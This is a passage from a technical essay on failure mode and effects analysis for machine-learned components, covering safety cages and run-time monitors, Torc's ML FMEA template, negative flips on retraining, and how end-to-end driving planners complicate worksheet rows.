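A safety cage is a set of rules that monitors the system and can block a command or force an action before the system reaches a dangerous state. ECSS warns that a cage that is too strict makes the model useless, while one that is too loose lets dangerous outputs through.

For the lander, ECSS proposes running a conventional distance algorithm alongside the model. If the two results aren't fairly close, the software checks whether the current data resemble the training data, and a gate then selects which result to use. Extra lidars or a camera could provide further measurements. In a related example, a spacecraft approaching another in orbit uses a learned model to estimate the distance between them. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, calculates the range in which that distance should lie, and an estimate outside that range raises an alarm.

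The two editions differ on which source to trust when two disagree. In the draft, ECSS suggested trusting the shorter distance, which favours the milder error. But a sensor stuck at a low value would then make the lander fire its engines far too high and waste its fuel. In the final edition, ECSS suggests trusting the conventional system, though it is less accurate, and giving it more weight as the lander nears the surface. This avoids the stuck-sensor problem only if the conventional system does not use the same sensor.

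A cage limits the size of an error without removing it. If the lander's cage accepts differences of up to 30 metres, and the conventional result is correct, a model that reads 30 metres too high passes the check. The simplified lander would still hit the surface at nearly 17 m/s. The team therefore has to plan the burn at least 30 metres higher and carry fuel for it. In the worksheet, the cage's limit becomes the error that the rest of the design must tolerate.

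The cage also lets engineers develop the model less strictly. ECSS sorts software into categories from A, the strictest, to D. A model whose failure could lose the mission belongs in category B if nothing else protects the lander. With a software cage developed to category B, the model can move down to C. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of testing for machine learning in cars, describes the same arrangement using ASILs, where a simple cage has the higher level and the complex function behind it needs only ordinary quality management.

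This works only if the cage doesn't fail along with the model. For category B applications, ECSS recommends that the cage and the model share as little hardware as possible. It also recommends against using one learned model to compensate for another ("Do not mitigate ML with more ML"), because a second model could bring new failure modes and conventional software is easier to qualify.

### Why a learned function rarely signals its own failure

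A cage is needed partly because the model cannot report its own mistakes. A network does the same multiplications and additions whether it gets an image right or wrong. No part of it breaks when it makes a mistake, and it has no correct answer to compare its output with.

Many networks do produce a confidence score, but it is a poor warning. A network that classifies images usually calculates one raw score z for each class and converts them with the softmax function:

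pᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σ e^zⱼ

Softmax outputs add up to 1, so they resemble probabilities. Suppose a landing camera's network has only three classes, "flat ground", "rock" and "crater", and lens flare produces raw scores of 6, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into 99 per cent confidence in flat ground, because it only compares the classes the network has, and there is no class for "none of these". *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), describes softmax as a way of scaling numbers that often yields overconfident predictions.

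A detector scores only the boxes it reports, so a missed boulder gets no score. A model that outputs a distance may give only that number unless its developers also designed it to estimate its uncertainty.

### What run-time monitors catch

Run-time monitors are meant to supply the missing warning during operation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first used fixed rules to check whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended limits. The second checked whether brightness, saturation and two other image properties were unusual compared with the training images. The third compared the network's internal values with those recorded when it had been right.

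The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not encountered in training. The detector made an error in 20.2 per cent of the images, under a fairly strict rule for how well its box had to fit the runway. Four percentages in the table are calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Detector's errors caught | Rejected images that contained an error | Errors among accepted images |
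|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Position rules | 20.5% | 23% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Detector's internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught 48 per cent of errors, but they did so by rejecting 41 per cent of all images. Rejecting that many images at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. The error rate was 20.2 per cent across all images and still 17.7 per cent among those the monitors accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

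The results on ordinary images don't support ECSS's advice. The monitor with fixed rules was barely better than chance at picking out errors, and the one that had learned from the detector's internal values was the best of the three. However, the position rules are meant to stop anyone from using the detector outside its intended conditions, rather than to pick out errors. A real aircraft on a normal approach would break them less often than these test images did.

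The monitors' ranking reversed when Dario and colleagues damaged the images. With the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 82 per cent of them. The monitor of its internal values caught only 6 per cent of those failures, because the noise had disturbed the values it relied on. The simple check of image properties caught all of them, but only by rejecting every image. ECSS's warning about common failures is therefore sound, but whether the monitor depends on the thing that failed seems to matter most. A learned monitor with its own sensor could be more independent than a conventional algorithm that shares the model's lidar.

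*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports better results for a learned monitor. The monitor compares a detector's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose vision network, and was trained on labelled examples of the detector missing people. On everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3 per cent of people without the monitor and 84.5 per cent in the photographs the monitor accepted, with the false alarm rate set at 5 per cent. Three methods that only look for unfamiliar inputs reached about 65 per cent, because many misses occur in familiar scenes.

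The monitor helped less on unfamiliar images. Across six other types of image, including sketches, paintings and bad weather, the detector found 29.1 per cent of the people on its own and 34.2 per cent with the monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues write in their conclusion that recall was 85 per cent on such images too, but their own results contradict this. A first landing at a new site is closer to these unfamiliar images than to the familiar ones.

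Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained several monitors to predict a car detector's errors from conditions such as weather, time of day and contrast. Even in ordinary driving, two of them did no better than chance. A neural network monitor left the least hazard from misses that could cause a collision with a stopped car, but it raised false alarms on 77 per cent of all images. Salvi and colleagues prefer their own monitor, which uses readable rules and raised false alarms on only 3 per cent, but it caught none of the dangerous misses. The published rates imply that there were only about 13 such misses, too few to rank the monitors reliably.

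ECSS's warning about new failure modes also fits SMIRK, whose learned safety cage rejected the construction worker after the detector had found him.

ECSS's advice is easier to follow for some functions than for others. A distance is a physical quantity, so a lidar or a conventional algorithm can check it without machine learning. Ferreira and colleagues consider comparisons with other sensors very powerful for geometric tasks, but not for identifying objects. They also note that switching to a simpler controller is often hard, because that controller may need the same learned perception. ECSS itself allows some learning from data in the cage, since its check for unfamiliar inputs relies on the training set.

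For the detection rating in an FMEA, a team should therefore measure what share of the model's errors each monitor catches and what share of correct outputs it rejects. The team should record the test conditions with both figures, because the runway results changed completely with noise. The draft's criticality number has no detection factor, and the probability is fixed at 4, so a cage can lower the number only by making the effect less severe. For the late burn, the effect would change from "lander crashes" to "lander switches to the conventional algorithm". That justifies a lower severity only if the switch happens early enough and the conventional algorithm can land the spacecraft by itself.

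## A trucking company's template: where the causes of a learned failure are entered

The lunar lander's worksheet listed two kinds of cause for a wrong height: a failed distance sensor and inputs that were rare in the model's training data. Engineers can check the sensor's own FMEA to see why it might fail. The rare inputs don't correspond to any part of the lander, because that weakness comes from choices people made about data long before launch.

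In an ordinary FMEA, analysts look for what *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) calls the "part-level causes" of each failure mode. A trained network has no such parts, so analysts have to enter something else. The York entry "incorrect interpretation of camera data" only restates the failure. An entry like "poor light" is more informative, but it describes when the network fails without explaining how it developed that weakness.

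Factories have the same problem with parts that can't be divided. If a cast steel bracket cracks, engineers have no smaller component to examine, so they check how the foundry made it, for example whether the metal cooled too fast. Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, has applied this approach to neural networks. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, from Torc and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, published the method in April 2025 as *Introducing The ML FMEA*.

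### Training as a production process

The method adapts process FMEA, in which each row concerns a step in making something. In an assembly-line example from *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* (2025), the step is "component placement" and the failure mode is misalignment. The cause is that someone taught the robot the wrong movement, the effect is a failed assembly, and the recommendation is to review the teaching procedure. Safety engineers are used to this kind of worksheet, and SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) covers products, processes and software in one standard.

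Schmitt and colleagues treat model development as the process and the model as its product. They divide development into eleven steps and list several failures for each. The table gives one failure from each step and the remedy they pair with it.

| Step | Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Engineers request too little data, or the wrong data | Define the problem clearly |
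| 2. Collect data | The recordings are incomplete | Record varied situations, including rare ones |
| 3. Ingest data | Data are incomplete or inaccurate after transfer | Automate the transfer |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data go into training | Check the data against a fixed format |
| 5. Preprocess data | Wrong scaling distorts the data | Automate the choice and calculation of the model's inputs |
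| 6. Train model | The model fits its training examples too closely or too loosely | Train and test on different portions of the data in turn (cross-validation) |
| 7. Tune model | Poor settings weaken the model | Search the possible settings systematically |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single measure | Use several measures |
| 9. Deploy model | The model keeps learning in service and learns something wrong | Switch off learning in service |
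| 10. Validate model | The test data do not represent real conditions | Test in the real world |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Nobody notices that performance has drifted | Monitor the model and its inputs |

Machine learning engineers already know most of these remedies, but according to Schmitt and colleagues, they tend to apply them after a model has performed badly instead of planning for failures in advance.

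The template has no separate step for labelling, which is a large gap for a pedestrian detector that learns from boxes drawn by people. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* in June 2025, one of the co-authors said that analysts often propose better training data to remedy a perception failure when the real cause may be systematic labelling errors. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) has since added a step for constructing the ground truth and a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system.

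### Two rows from the template

The template turns the list into a worksheet. In each row, Schmitt and colleagues have already filled in a step, a failure mode, a possible cause and a known mitigation. The team adds the effect on the whole system, the ratings and any further actions.

The table below shows one worked row for data collection and one for preprocessing. The first three entries in each column follow the paper, and the rest are invented for a truck's pedestrian detector.

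| Column | Collect data | Preprocess data |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Incomplete or insufficient training data | Insufficient data preprocessing |
| Cause | Incomplete or insufficient data collected | Incorrect normalisation or scaling |
| Mitigation | Diverse and representative sampling | Automated feature engineering |
| Example | Recording trips end before sunset | Software reduces the camera's 4,096 brightness levels to 256 |
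| Effect | Detector misses pedestrians at dusk | Detector misses pedestrians at dusk |
| A more specific control | Minimum number of pedestrians recorded at dusk | Comparison of dark images before and after scaling |

In the preprocessing example, suppose the software divides each brightness value by 16 and drops the remainder. By day, a person's dark coat at 400 and the road behind it at 1,200 become 25 and 75, so the person stands out. At dusk, the coat might be at 40 and the road at 47. Both become 2, and the person disappears before the image reaches the network. Ten thousand more images taken at dusk would not help here, although they might in the data collection example.

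Some of the template's mitigations don't fit their causes well. Automated feature engineering, in which software chooses and calculates the model's inputs, would not correct a wrong divisor and might apply it to every image. For a wrong choice of algorithm, the paper recommends tuning the model's settings, which leaves the wrong algorithm in place. At Torc's event, Schmitt presented better remedies for that failure, such as training several types of model on the same data and comparing them.

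The heading of the failure mode column refers to failures of the model, but "insufficient data preprocessing" is a failure of a development step. The paper's comparison with process FMEA also matches the cause column to the standard column for effects, presumably by mistake. A team can avoid this confusion by entering the failure of the development step in the failure mode column and the model's resulting error in the effect column.

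The ratings are harder to fix. A factory that makes 100,000 brackets can count how many crack, but a gap in the training data affects every truck that runs the detector. An occurrence rating for "recording trips end before sunset" can therefore only be the team's estimate of how likely it is to make that mistake. In 2026, Schmitt and colleagues introduced new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning.

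### Little evidence of use

The 2025 paper doesn't apply the method to a real model, and it calls for a proof of concept. At Torc's event two months later, Schmitt described the paper as "really conceptual" and said Torc had been trying the method on one of its models for several months. The abstract of the 2026 paper calls the method "proven" and mentions applications to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot, but gives no measured results, such as how many faults the method uncovered or whether the models improved.

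It would take fairly little work to test the template fairly. Someone could plant known faults in a training process, such as a batch of shifted labels or a season missing from the data, and compare how many faults teams find with and without the template.

Until then, a completed template is evidence that a team considered each step, but not that the steps went well. Schmitt and colleagues go further and suggest that it can support a claim that developers worked with "the highest level of rigor". One co-author was more cautious at the event, saying that the FMEA doesn't determine how much rigour a model needs. That has to come from a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle.

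### New faults but no new failure mode

Eight years earlier, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) at the University of Waterloo had separated faults in development from failures at the output. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, they asked whether machine learning brings faults and failure modes that programmed software doesn't have.

They concluded that machine learning does bring new faults, though fewer than some catalogues list. If a neuron randomly changes its connections in service, the fault is a conventional one in the software that runs the network, but faults in the training set, the learning algorithm or the network's structure are specific to machine learning. They recommended that ISO 26262 explicitly cover the stages of machine learning development and require suitable tools for finding such faults. The ML FMEA is one attempt to list these faults.

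Salay and colleagues found nothing new about the failure modes of a learned component. Any fault can only make the component wrong more often, so the failure is always an incorrect output for some input, as are most failures of ordinary software. They therefore concluded that the existing recommendations in ISO 26262 for analysing failures also apply to learned components.

This is right at the output, because the missing dusk images and the wrong divisor are very different faults, but both make the detector return an empty list for an image with a person in it. However, the 132 speed limit confusions showed that "incorrect output for some input" is too coarse for a worksheet. Two of the three authors later helped create Classification Failure Mode Effects Analysis, which lists such errors separately.

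The conclusion about failure analysis is harder to accept, because an FMEA must also identify causes and controls. If an ordinary program returns a wrong output, a programmer can rerun it with the same input and step through the code to find where the result first goes wrong. Engineers can't do this with a neural network, because nobody has specified what its intermediate values should be.

An entry in the cause column for a learned function is a hypothesis for the team to test, even if the column looks the same as it does for a corroded connector. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) points out that FMEA generally aims for comprehensive coverage more than long causal chains. It cites a study in which the causes inferred from FMEA records were less detailed than those that experts listed.

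The argument also doesn't show that anyone can name the triggering condition in advance. If a program stores a vehicle's speed in eight bits, an engineer can read the code and predict that it will fail above 255 km/h, but nobody can read "fails at dusk" from a network's weights. People list dusk in worksheets because they know it is hard to see then. If the same network misses people standing in front of a certain type of railing, probably nobody will write that row until it has happened. When someone at Torc's event asked about such unknown conditions, a co-author answered that following the steps helps experts think of more possibilities, but that the method is not a "silver bullet".

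Salay and colleagues recognised much of this. They wrote that a training set is necessarily incomplete, and recommended controls that work even if nobody knows the cause of a failure. One is to run two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, and treat disagreement as a warning. Another is to check the output against a partial specification, for example by rejecting any "pedestrian" more than 9 feet tall.

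### Retraining can break something else

Engineers usually repair a learned function by retraining it, and this can change behaviour unrelated to the fault. Salay and colleagues noted that training can produce a different result even with the same data, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

Researchers call an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures how common these are with the negative flip rate:

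NFR = (inputs the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) / (all test inputs)

Suppose a detector misses 500 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test, and 400 after retraining with more dusk images. The new version may have fixed 250 of the old misses and added 150 new ones, a negative flip rate of 1.5 per cent. If the 150 are mostly children in daylight, the truck may have become more dangerous even though the detector's miss rate fell from 5 to 4 per cent.

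Adding data in the most straightforward way does cause this problem. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining the original starting model on the old and new data together improves performance but leads to a high negative flip rate. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes the same effect when developers keep the data and change only the network's architecture. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) studies it in models that receive new training examples in stages, and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies it in models that must learn additional classes.

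Repairs to ordinary software can also break other things, but a programmer can often work out which functions use the changed code and concentrate on retesting those. Retraining may change every weight, so the team has to repeat the tests for every row that depends on the network, including rows it had closed. The negative flip rate is an average, so the team should calculate it separately for each group of pedestrians. If a serious flip still reaches the road, the company can return to the earlier version, whose weaknesses it already knows. Schmitt and colleagues list the lack of such a rollback as a failure of the deployment step.

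### From missed pedestrians to a recording schedule

The template is most useful in combination with a functional FMEA. The table joins the two in an invented example.

| Column | Functional FMEA | Process FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Detect pedestrians | Collect data |
| Failure mode | Misses 12 per cent of pedestrians at dusk, when the limit is 7 | Training set contains too few pedestrians at dusk |
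| Effect | Truck brakes too late or not at all | Detector misses pedestrians at dusk |
| Cause | Training set contains too few pedestrians at dusk | Recording trips end before sunset |
| Control | Lower speed at dusk until a new version passes the tests | Later trips, and a minimum number of pedestrians at dusk |

The failure mode in the process row is the cause in the functional row. The same rule links a corroded connector's FMEA to the coolant sensor's, except that here the lower level is a development step instead of a part. Dusk is the triggering condition, so it belongs in the failure mode, not the cause column. A lower speed at dusk limits the harm whatever the cause, but later recording trips help only if the missing images are the cause.

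To establish that link, the team would need several kinds of evidence:

1. The detector misses more people at dusk than by day when they are equally far away and similarly dressed. Otherwise the problem might be dark winter coats.
2. The time stamps on the training images show that few of them were taken at dusk, compared with how often the trucks will drive then.
3. Other steps are not to blame. The labellers marked the pedestrians in the few dusk images there are, and the scaling software kept enough contrast for the person to remain visible.
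4. Adding dusk images reduces the misses, and adding the same number of daytime images does not.

The fourth point requires an experiment. The team could train five networks with 20,000 extra dusk images and five with 20,000 extra daytime images, keeping everything else the same. If the networks with extra dusk images miss 5 to 6 per cent of pedestrians at dusk and the others miss 11 to 13 per cent, the dusk images caused the difference. Training only one network of each kind would give weaker evidence, because results vary between training runs.

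The test images have to come from different trips than the training images. Cross-validation only divides up the existing data, so if the whole set lacks images taken at dusk, it can't reveal that. Schmitt and colleagues list test data that depend on the training data as a failure of step 10, and their remedy is to collect an independent set.

Even a clear result would leave some doubt about the cause, because the extra images might be compensating for another weakness, such as a camera that delivers little contrast in dim light. This doubt matters less for deciding whether to release the new version, because the team can measure its miss rate directly. But if the next truck has the same camera and the worksheet lists only the recording schedule as the cause, the misses may return.

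If the experiment supports the link, the team can use its records to decide which step to change. If nobody asked for images taken at dusk, the mistake was in the data request. If the request included dusk but the drivers went home before sunset, the mistake was in the data collection. Unlike the inside of a network, this part of the causal chain consists of decisions that people made and can look up.

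The team then has to word the new request carefully, because clock time alone is a poor way to ask for dusk. Schmitt and colleagues suggest constraints such as season and time of day. In London, the sun sets shortly before 4 pm in late December and after 9 pm in late June, so trips between 5 and 7 pm would record darkness in winter and full daylight in summer. A request for images taken with the sun between the horizon and 6 degrees below it would work all year.

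## End-to-end driving: when "detect pedestrians" is not a separate part

After retraining a pedestrian detector, engineers can compare the boxes it reports with the old version's. Some newer systems use end-to-end driving, in which one network receives the camera images and returns a path for the car to follow. No part of the network has the task of reporting pedestrians, so engineers have no boxes to compare. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* that companies such as Wayve are deploying learned models of this kind on public streets.

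### From separate detectors to a single network

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes a typical architecture in which perception has eight separate computer vision components, each for a particular sensor or task. Developers can set an accuracy target for each component in each driving scenario, and an FMEA team can give each component its own row.

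Designers can save computing power by sharing layers between tasks. Detecting pedestrians, lane lines and traffic lights starts with finding edges and shapes, so one set of layers can do this for all three tasks and pass the result to a small output network, called a head, for each one. Testers can still check each head's output.

UniAD, a research system from 2023, trains perception and planning together. It tracks objects, maps the road, forecasts movements and predicts which space other vehicles will occupy, and a learned planner then produces a path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes UniAD as a turning point because its designers optimised all these steps for the final plan instead of treating each as a goal in itself. Testers can still display the object boxes and the map, but the planner works from the internal values behind those outputs,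 so a correct box doesn't guarantee that the path accounts for the object.

Other planners learn without labelled objects or maps. *GGDriver* (2026) calls them perception-free, as opposed to perception-supervised systems such as UniAD. The table compares the designs.

| Design | Rows a team can write | Observable output | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detector | Detect pedestrians | Boxes | Boxes that match the labels |
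| Shared layers with several heads | Detect pedestrians, detect lane lines, read traffic lights, and a row for the shared layers | Boxes, lines and light colours | A match with the labels for each head |
| Joint system with readable outputs | The same perception rows, and "plan a path" | Boxes, map, forecasts and path | Labels for perception, safe driving for the path |
| Camera images straight to a path | Yield to pedestrians, stop at red lights, keep to the lane | Path only | Any path that is safe and lawful in that scene |

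### How shared layers make functions fail together

Suppose a pedestrian is on a crossing and the traffic light for the car is red. The car has two reasons to stop, so an analyst might list the red light as a safeguard in the row for missed pedestrians. That is reasonable if separate networks detect the pedestrian and the light. But if both detection heads depend on the same layers, low sun could disturb those layers and cause the car to miss both at once.

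If each head fails in 1 scene in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 scene in a million. But if a tenth of each head's failures come from the shared layers and affect both heads, both fail in about 1 scene in 10,000, a hundred times as often. The two rows would be the same in both cases.

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) found this kind of sharing in GTRS, a planner that scores candidate paths with a separate head for each criterion, such as collisions, progress or obeying traffic lights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a limited number of active "features", in the hope that each corresponds to something recognisable. One group of features responded to a vehicle directly ahead and influenced every head, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the planner had learned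 that a close vehicle in front often means a junction.

They then set three other features to zero and scored the paths the planner chose. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding collisions that are the car's fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
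| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The overall score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Inserting the autoencoder had made the driving slightly worse, so the fair comparison is with the planner's original score of 0.524. The result is promising as a repair, but it also means that three internal features affected at least four functions, which an FMEA worksheet would normally list in separate rows.

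These heads score paths, so the experiment doesn't measure how often object detectors with shared layers fail together. A team can measure that if its test images have labels for every task. It would add a row to the FMEA for the shared layers, with the failure mode "two or more heads are wrong in the same image", and count how often this happens. The best control is a sensor and a program that use none of those layers.

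### Whether the planner uses the perception it displays

In a joint system like UniAD, a team can list "detect pedestrians" as a function and test it against labels. Filling in the effect column is harder, because the team has to know how failing to detect a pedestrian changes the planned path.

Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025) tested this in *MAP* on UniV2X, a joint system that also uses data from roadside equipment. They masked the output of one part at a time, then measured how far the planned path was from the recorded one and how often it led to a collision.

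| Masked output | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.46 m | 0.34% |
| Object tracking | 3.43 m | 0.74% |
| Map of the road | 3.46 m | 0.44% |
| Motion forecasts | 3.43 m | 0.74% |

Yin and colleagues call the losses marginal and suspect that the planner makes poor use of these parts. That fits the path error, which improved slightly without tracking. But the collision rate more than doubled, which would matter more to a safety analyst. The evidence is thin either way, because the percentages are consistent with about 675 test cases, so the number of collisions within 4.5 seconds would have risen from 4 to 7.

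*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed detected road users one at a time from the input to the planner of SparseDrive, another joint system. It tested 4,016 detections in 81 sets of camera images and counted an object as relevant if its position, speed and type suggested it could physically affect the car. On average, removing a relevant object changed the planned path 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one, so this planner does use its detections. In some images, however, removing the most influential irrelevant object changed the path as much as removing a relevant one.

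This method can only remove objects that the system has detected. It can show what would happen if the detector missed a pedestrian it now detects, which is useful for the effect column, but it can't reveal a pedestrian the detector has already missed.

Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, took the opposite approach, replacing UniAD's planner and leaving its perception unchanged. The 16 replacements were textbook methods that use the objects, forecasts and road areas that UniAD outputs. Look tested them in a simulator that reconstructs real streets and adds other cars. Nine scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the average score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100.

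The difference was largest for stationary and oncoming cars. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the best textbook planner did so in 13. In many of these crashes, the perception output was apparently good enough to avoid the car, so the failure belongs in the planning row, and better detection might not have helped.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of all 436 scenarios. The best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of these, and Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the cause could be perception, planning or both. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner neither hit a car nor finished. Running both planners with the simulator's true object positions would help separate the causes, but Look leaves that for future work.

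Even the 31 cases are less clear than they seem. Once the two planners choose different paths, their cameras record different images, so the same perception network may detect a car in one run and miss it in the other. The textbook planner also started more slowly, which gave it more time. But this caution doesn't explain the whole gain, which was largest where the two planners drove at similar speeds.

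Other comparisons also suggest that good perception doesn't ensure good planning. In *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), two planners with nearly identical perception modules scored 61.37 and 44.31 on the same driving benchmark. Changing two major parts of the better planner to resemble the weaker one reduced its score only to 58.39. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests that UniAD is weak partly because its planner compresses everything about the scene into a single internal summary. With the same training objective, a planner with a separate summary for each driving criterion scored 59.44, while UniAD's scored 40.50.

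An FMEA row for a joint system therefore needs two measurements: how often the detector misses a pedestrian, and how much the path changes when testers delete a detected pedestrian from the planner's input. If deleting a pedestrian directly ahead hardly changes the path, the car has a planning failure even if the detector is perfect.

### Two models that output a path

Gagvani and colleagues built a small camera-to-path model called SMTS and trained it on 250,000 samples from a Waymo dataset. It receives an image from one front camera, the car's movements over the past four seconds and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It generates 50 candidate paths for the next five seconds, estimates how far each would be from a human driver's path, and selects the one with the lowest estimate. During training it also learned to estimate depth, but it has no output for pedestrians, lanes or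 traffic lights.

Its paths were an average of 1.40 metres from the human driver's on recordings it had not trained on. That figure can't serve as the tolerance for "yield to pedestrians", because an error of 1.4 metres may be harmless on an empty road and fatal beside a pedestrian. Path error is also a poor test of perception. In a comparison that Look cites, a small network that used only the car's own motion had an average error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.66 for UniAD. A car usually keeps moving much as it was, so a network can predict most recorded paths without a camera.

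NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 is much larger, with an image encoder of 27 blocks, a language model of 36 layers and a path generator of another 36 (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026, *What Do They See?*). It belongs to a family of driving models that can also output their reasoning as text. Panda and colleagues warn that such explanations do not establish which objects influenced the path. A sentence such as "slowing for a pedestrian" resembles a perception output, but the car might have slowed because of the vehicle ahead. An FMEA team could check the sentence against the scene but would still have to test the path separately.

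Both studies tested the model on its own with recorded images, so no other system could reject a dangerous path. On the road, an independent check would have to do so. UniAD's final step moves the path away from the predicted positions of other vehicles, but this is a weak check because the prediction comes from the same network as the path. If a vehicle is missing from the prediction, the path can still go through it.

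In their 2017 paper on ISO 26262, Salay and colleagues suggested a "safety envelope" that would let a learned component choose only among behaviours known to be safe. But whether driving on is safe depends on whether someone is in the road, so the envelope needs its own way of finding people, such as a separate emergency braking system with its own radar. Uber's test car in Tempe had an emergency braking system from Volvo, but Uber had switched it off. A separate braking system would also restore a separate "detect pedestrians" row to the analysis, at least for emergencies.

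### Looking for a pedestrian inside the network

Engineers can test some functions of a camera-to-path model without examining its internal values. Gagvani and colleagues edited images while keeping the car's earlier movement and route instruction the same. When they changed a green light to red, the model's path changed from driving on to stopping. A team could similarly add a pedestrian in the car's lane and count how often the path fails to change. This count would measure failures for the row "yield to pedestrians", provided the edited images are realistic and the right response is clear. An unchanged path may be correct if the pedestrian is standing on the pavement.

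They also used sparse autoencoders to find the features inside the model that changed most when they added pedestrians, added stop signs or turned traffic lights red. Then they increased each feature directly and measured whether the car braked more. If a feature rises when a pedestrian appears and the model uses it to brake, increasing the feature should increase braking.

The results matched this expectation in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that respond to the image don't have a clear effect on braking. Features also grouped by route, matching the instruction to go straight, left or right with 98.3 per cent accuracy, which is unsurprising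 because the instruction was one of the model's inputs.

Panda and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1 by removing objects, one at a time, from images of 210 street scenes, which gave 3,062 edited images. Removing a person moved the predicted path by 0.46 metres on average, compared with 0.35 for a car, 0.48 for a traffic light and 0.66 for a bus. These averages look sensible, but the results for individual objects were unstable. Over three runs with different random settings, only 5.7 per cent of objects kept the same rank for influence within their scene. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. The test used a single still image with the other cameras blank, so it may not represent how the model drives.

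They then compared the model's internal values with and without each object. In about 17 per cent of cases, which they call "silent", removing the object had little effect on the values at the point where the language model hands over to the path generator, but a large effect on the output. A monitor at that point could miss such cases. The percentage depends on how they defined "little" and "large". They split both measures at the median, so half of all cases had a "little" effect on the internal values by definition, and 25 per cent would have counted as silent if the two measures had been unrelated.

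Panda and colleagues also tested whether they could read the removed object's name from the language model's internal values. Removing the object changed the probability of the right name by only about 1 in 100,000, and for buses the probability rose. They conclude that the model doesn't represent objects by name at any layer. A safer conclusion is that this method, which researchers developed for text, doesn't find such names.

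Even if a better method finds a feature that rises whenever a pedestrian is in view, the team can't treat it as a pedestrian detector in an FMEA, because the feature has no requirement to meet, such as a distance at which it must respond. The same is true of a unit that responds to wheels. The path may also depend on other features that carry the same information. Salay and colleagues add that such structure emerges during training and can change arbitrarily when developers retrain with slightly different data, so the team would have to find the feature again after each update.

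Developers could make the feature into a component by attaching an output to it, setting a threshold, testing the output on labelled pedestrians and making the car brake when the output exceeds the threshold. The worksheet row would then describe the pedestrian head they had added to the network.

Internal features are more useful as a source of ideas about causes. The link between the car ahead and the traffic light score in GTRS suggests testing how the planner handles a red light when the car in front drives through it. Motzkus and Bernhard also found that removing the rear camera's images from iPAD, another planner, didn't change its features at all. An analyst who had listed "rear camera fails" as a cause of unsafe lane changes would learn that the planner wasn't using the camera even when it worked.

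### Should the row move up to "yield to pedestrians"?

One position is that functional FMEA doesn't require seeing inside a part. If no part reports pedestrians, the team can move up a level and analyse "yield to pedestrians", which is the function people outside the car care about. European space engineers already treat a trained model as a black box, and a car's path is as observable as the bounding boxes a detector draws.

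The Tempe crash supports this position. The row "yield to a person crossing away from a crosswalk" would have covered it whatever the cause, but analysts could not have predicted it from any single row about classification. They also wouldn't need the planner's policy, which Classification Failure Mode Effects Analysis requires, because they can observe the effect directly by testing the whole system.

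The argument against the higher row is that it loses most of what made the analysis useful, and the Tempe crash supports this too. Uber's system had recorded its classes and predicted paths, so investigators could trace the wrong prediction to a rule that Uber could change. A camera-to-path network would have left them with only the images and a path that went through the pedestrian. Uber's engineers could have retrained it on more people crossing at night, but they would have been guessing that this was the right fix.

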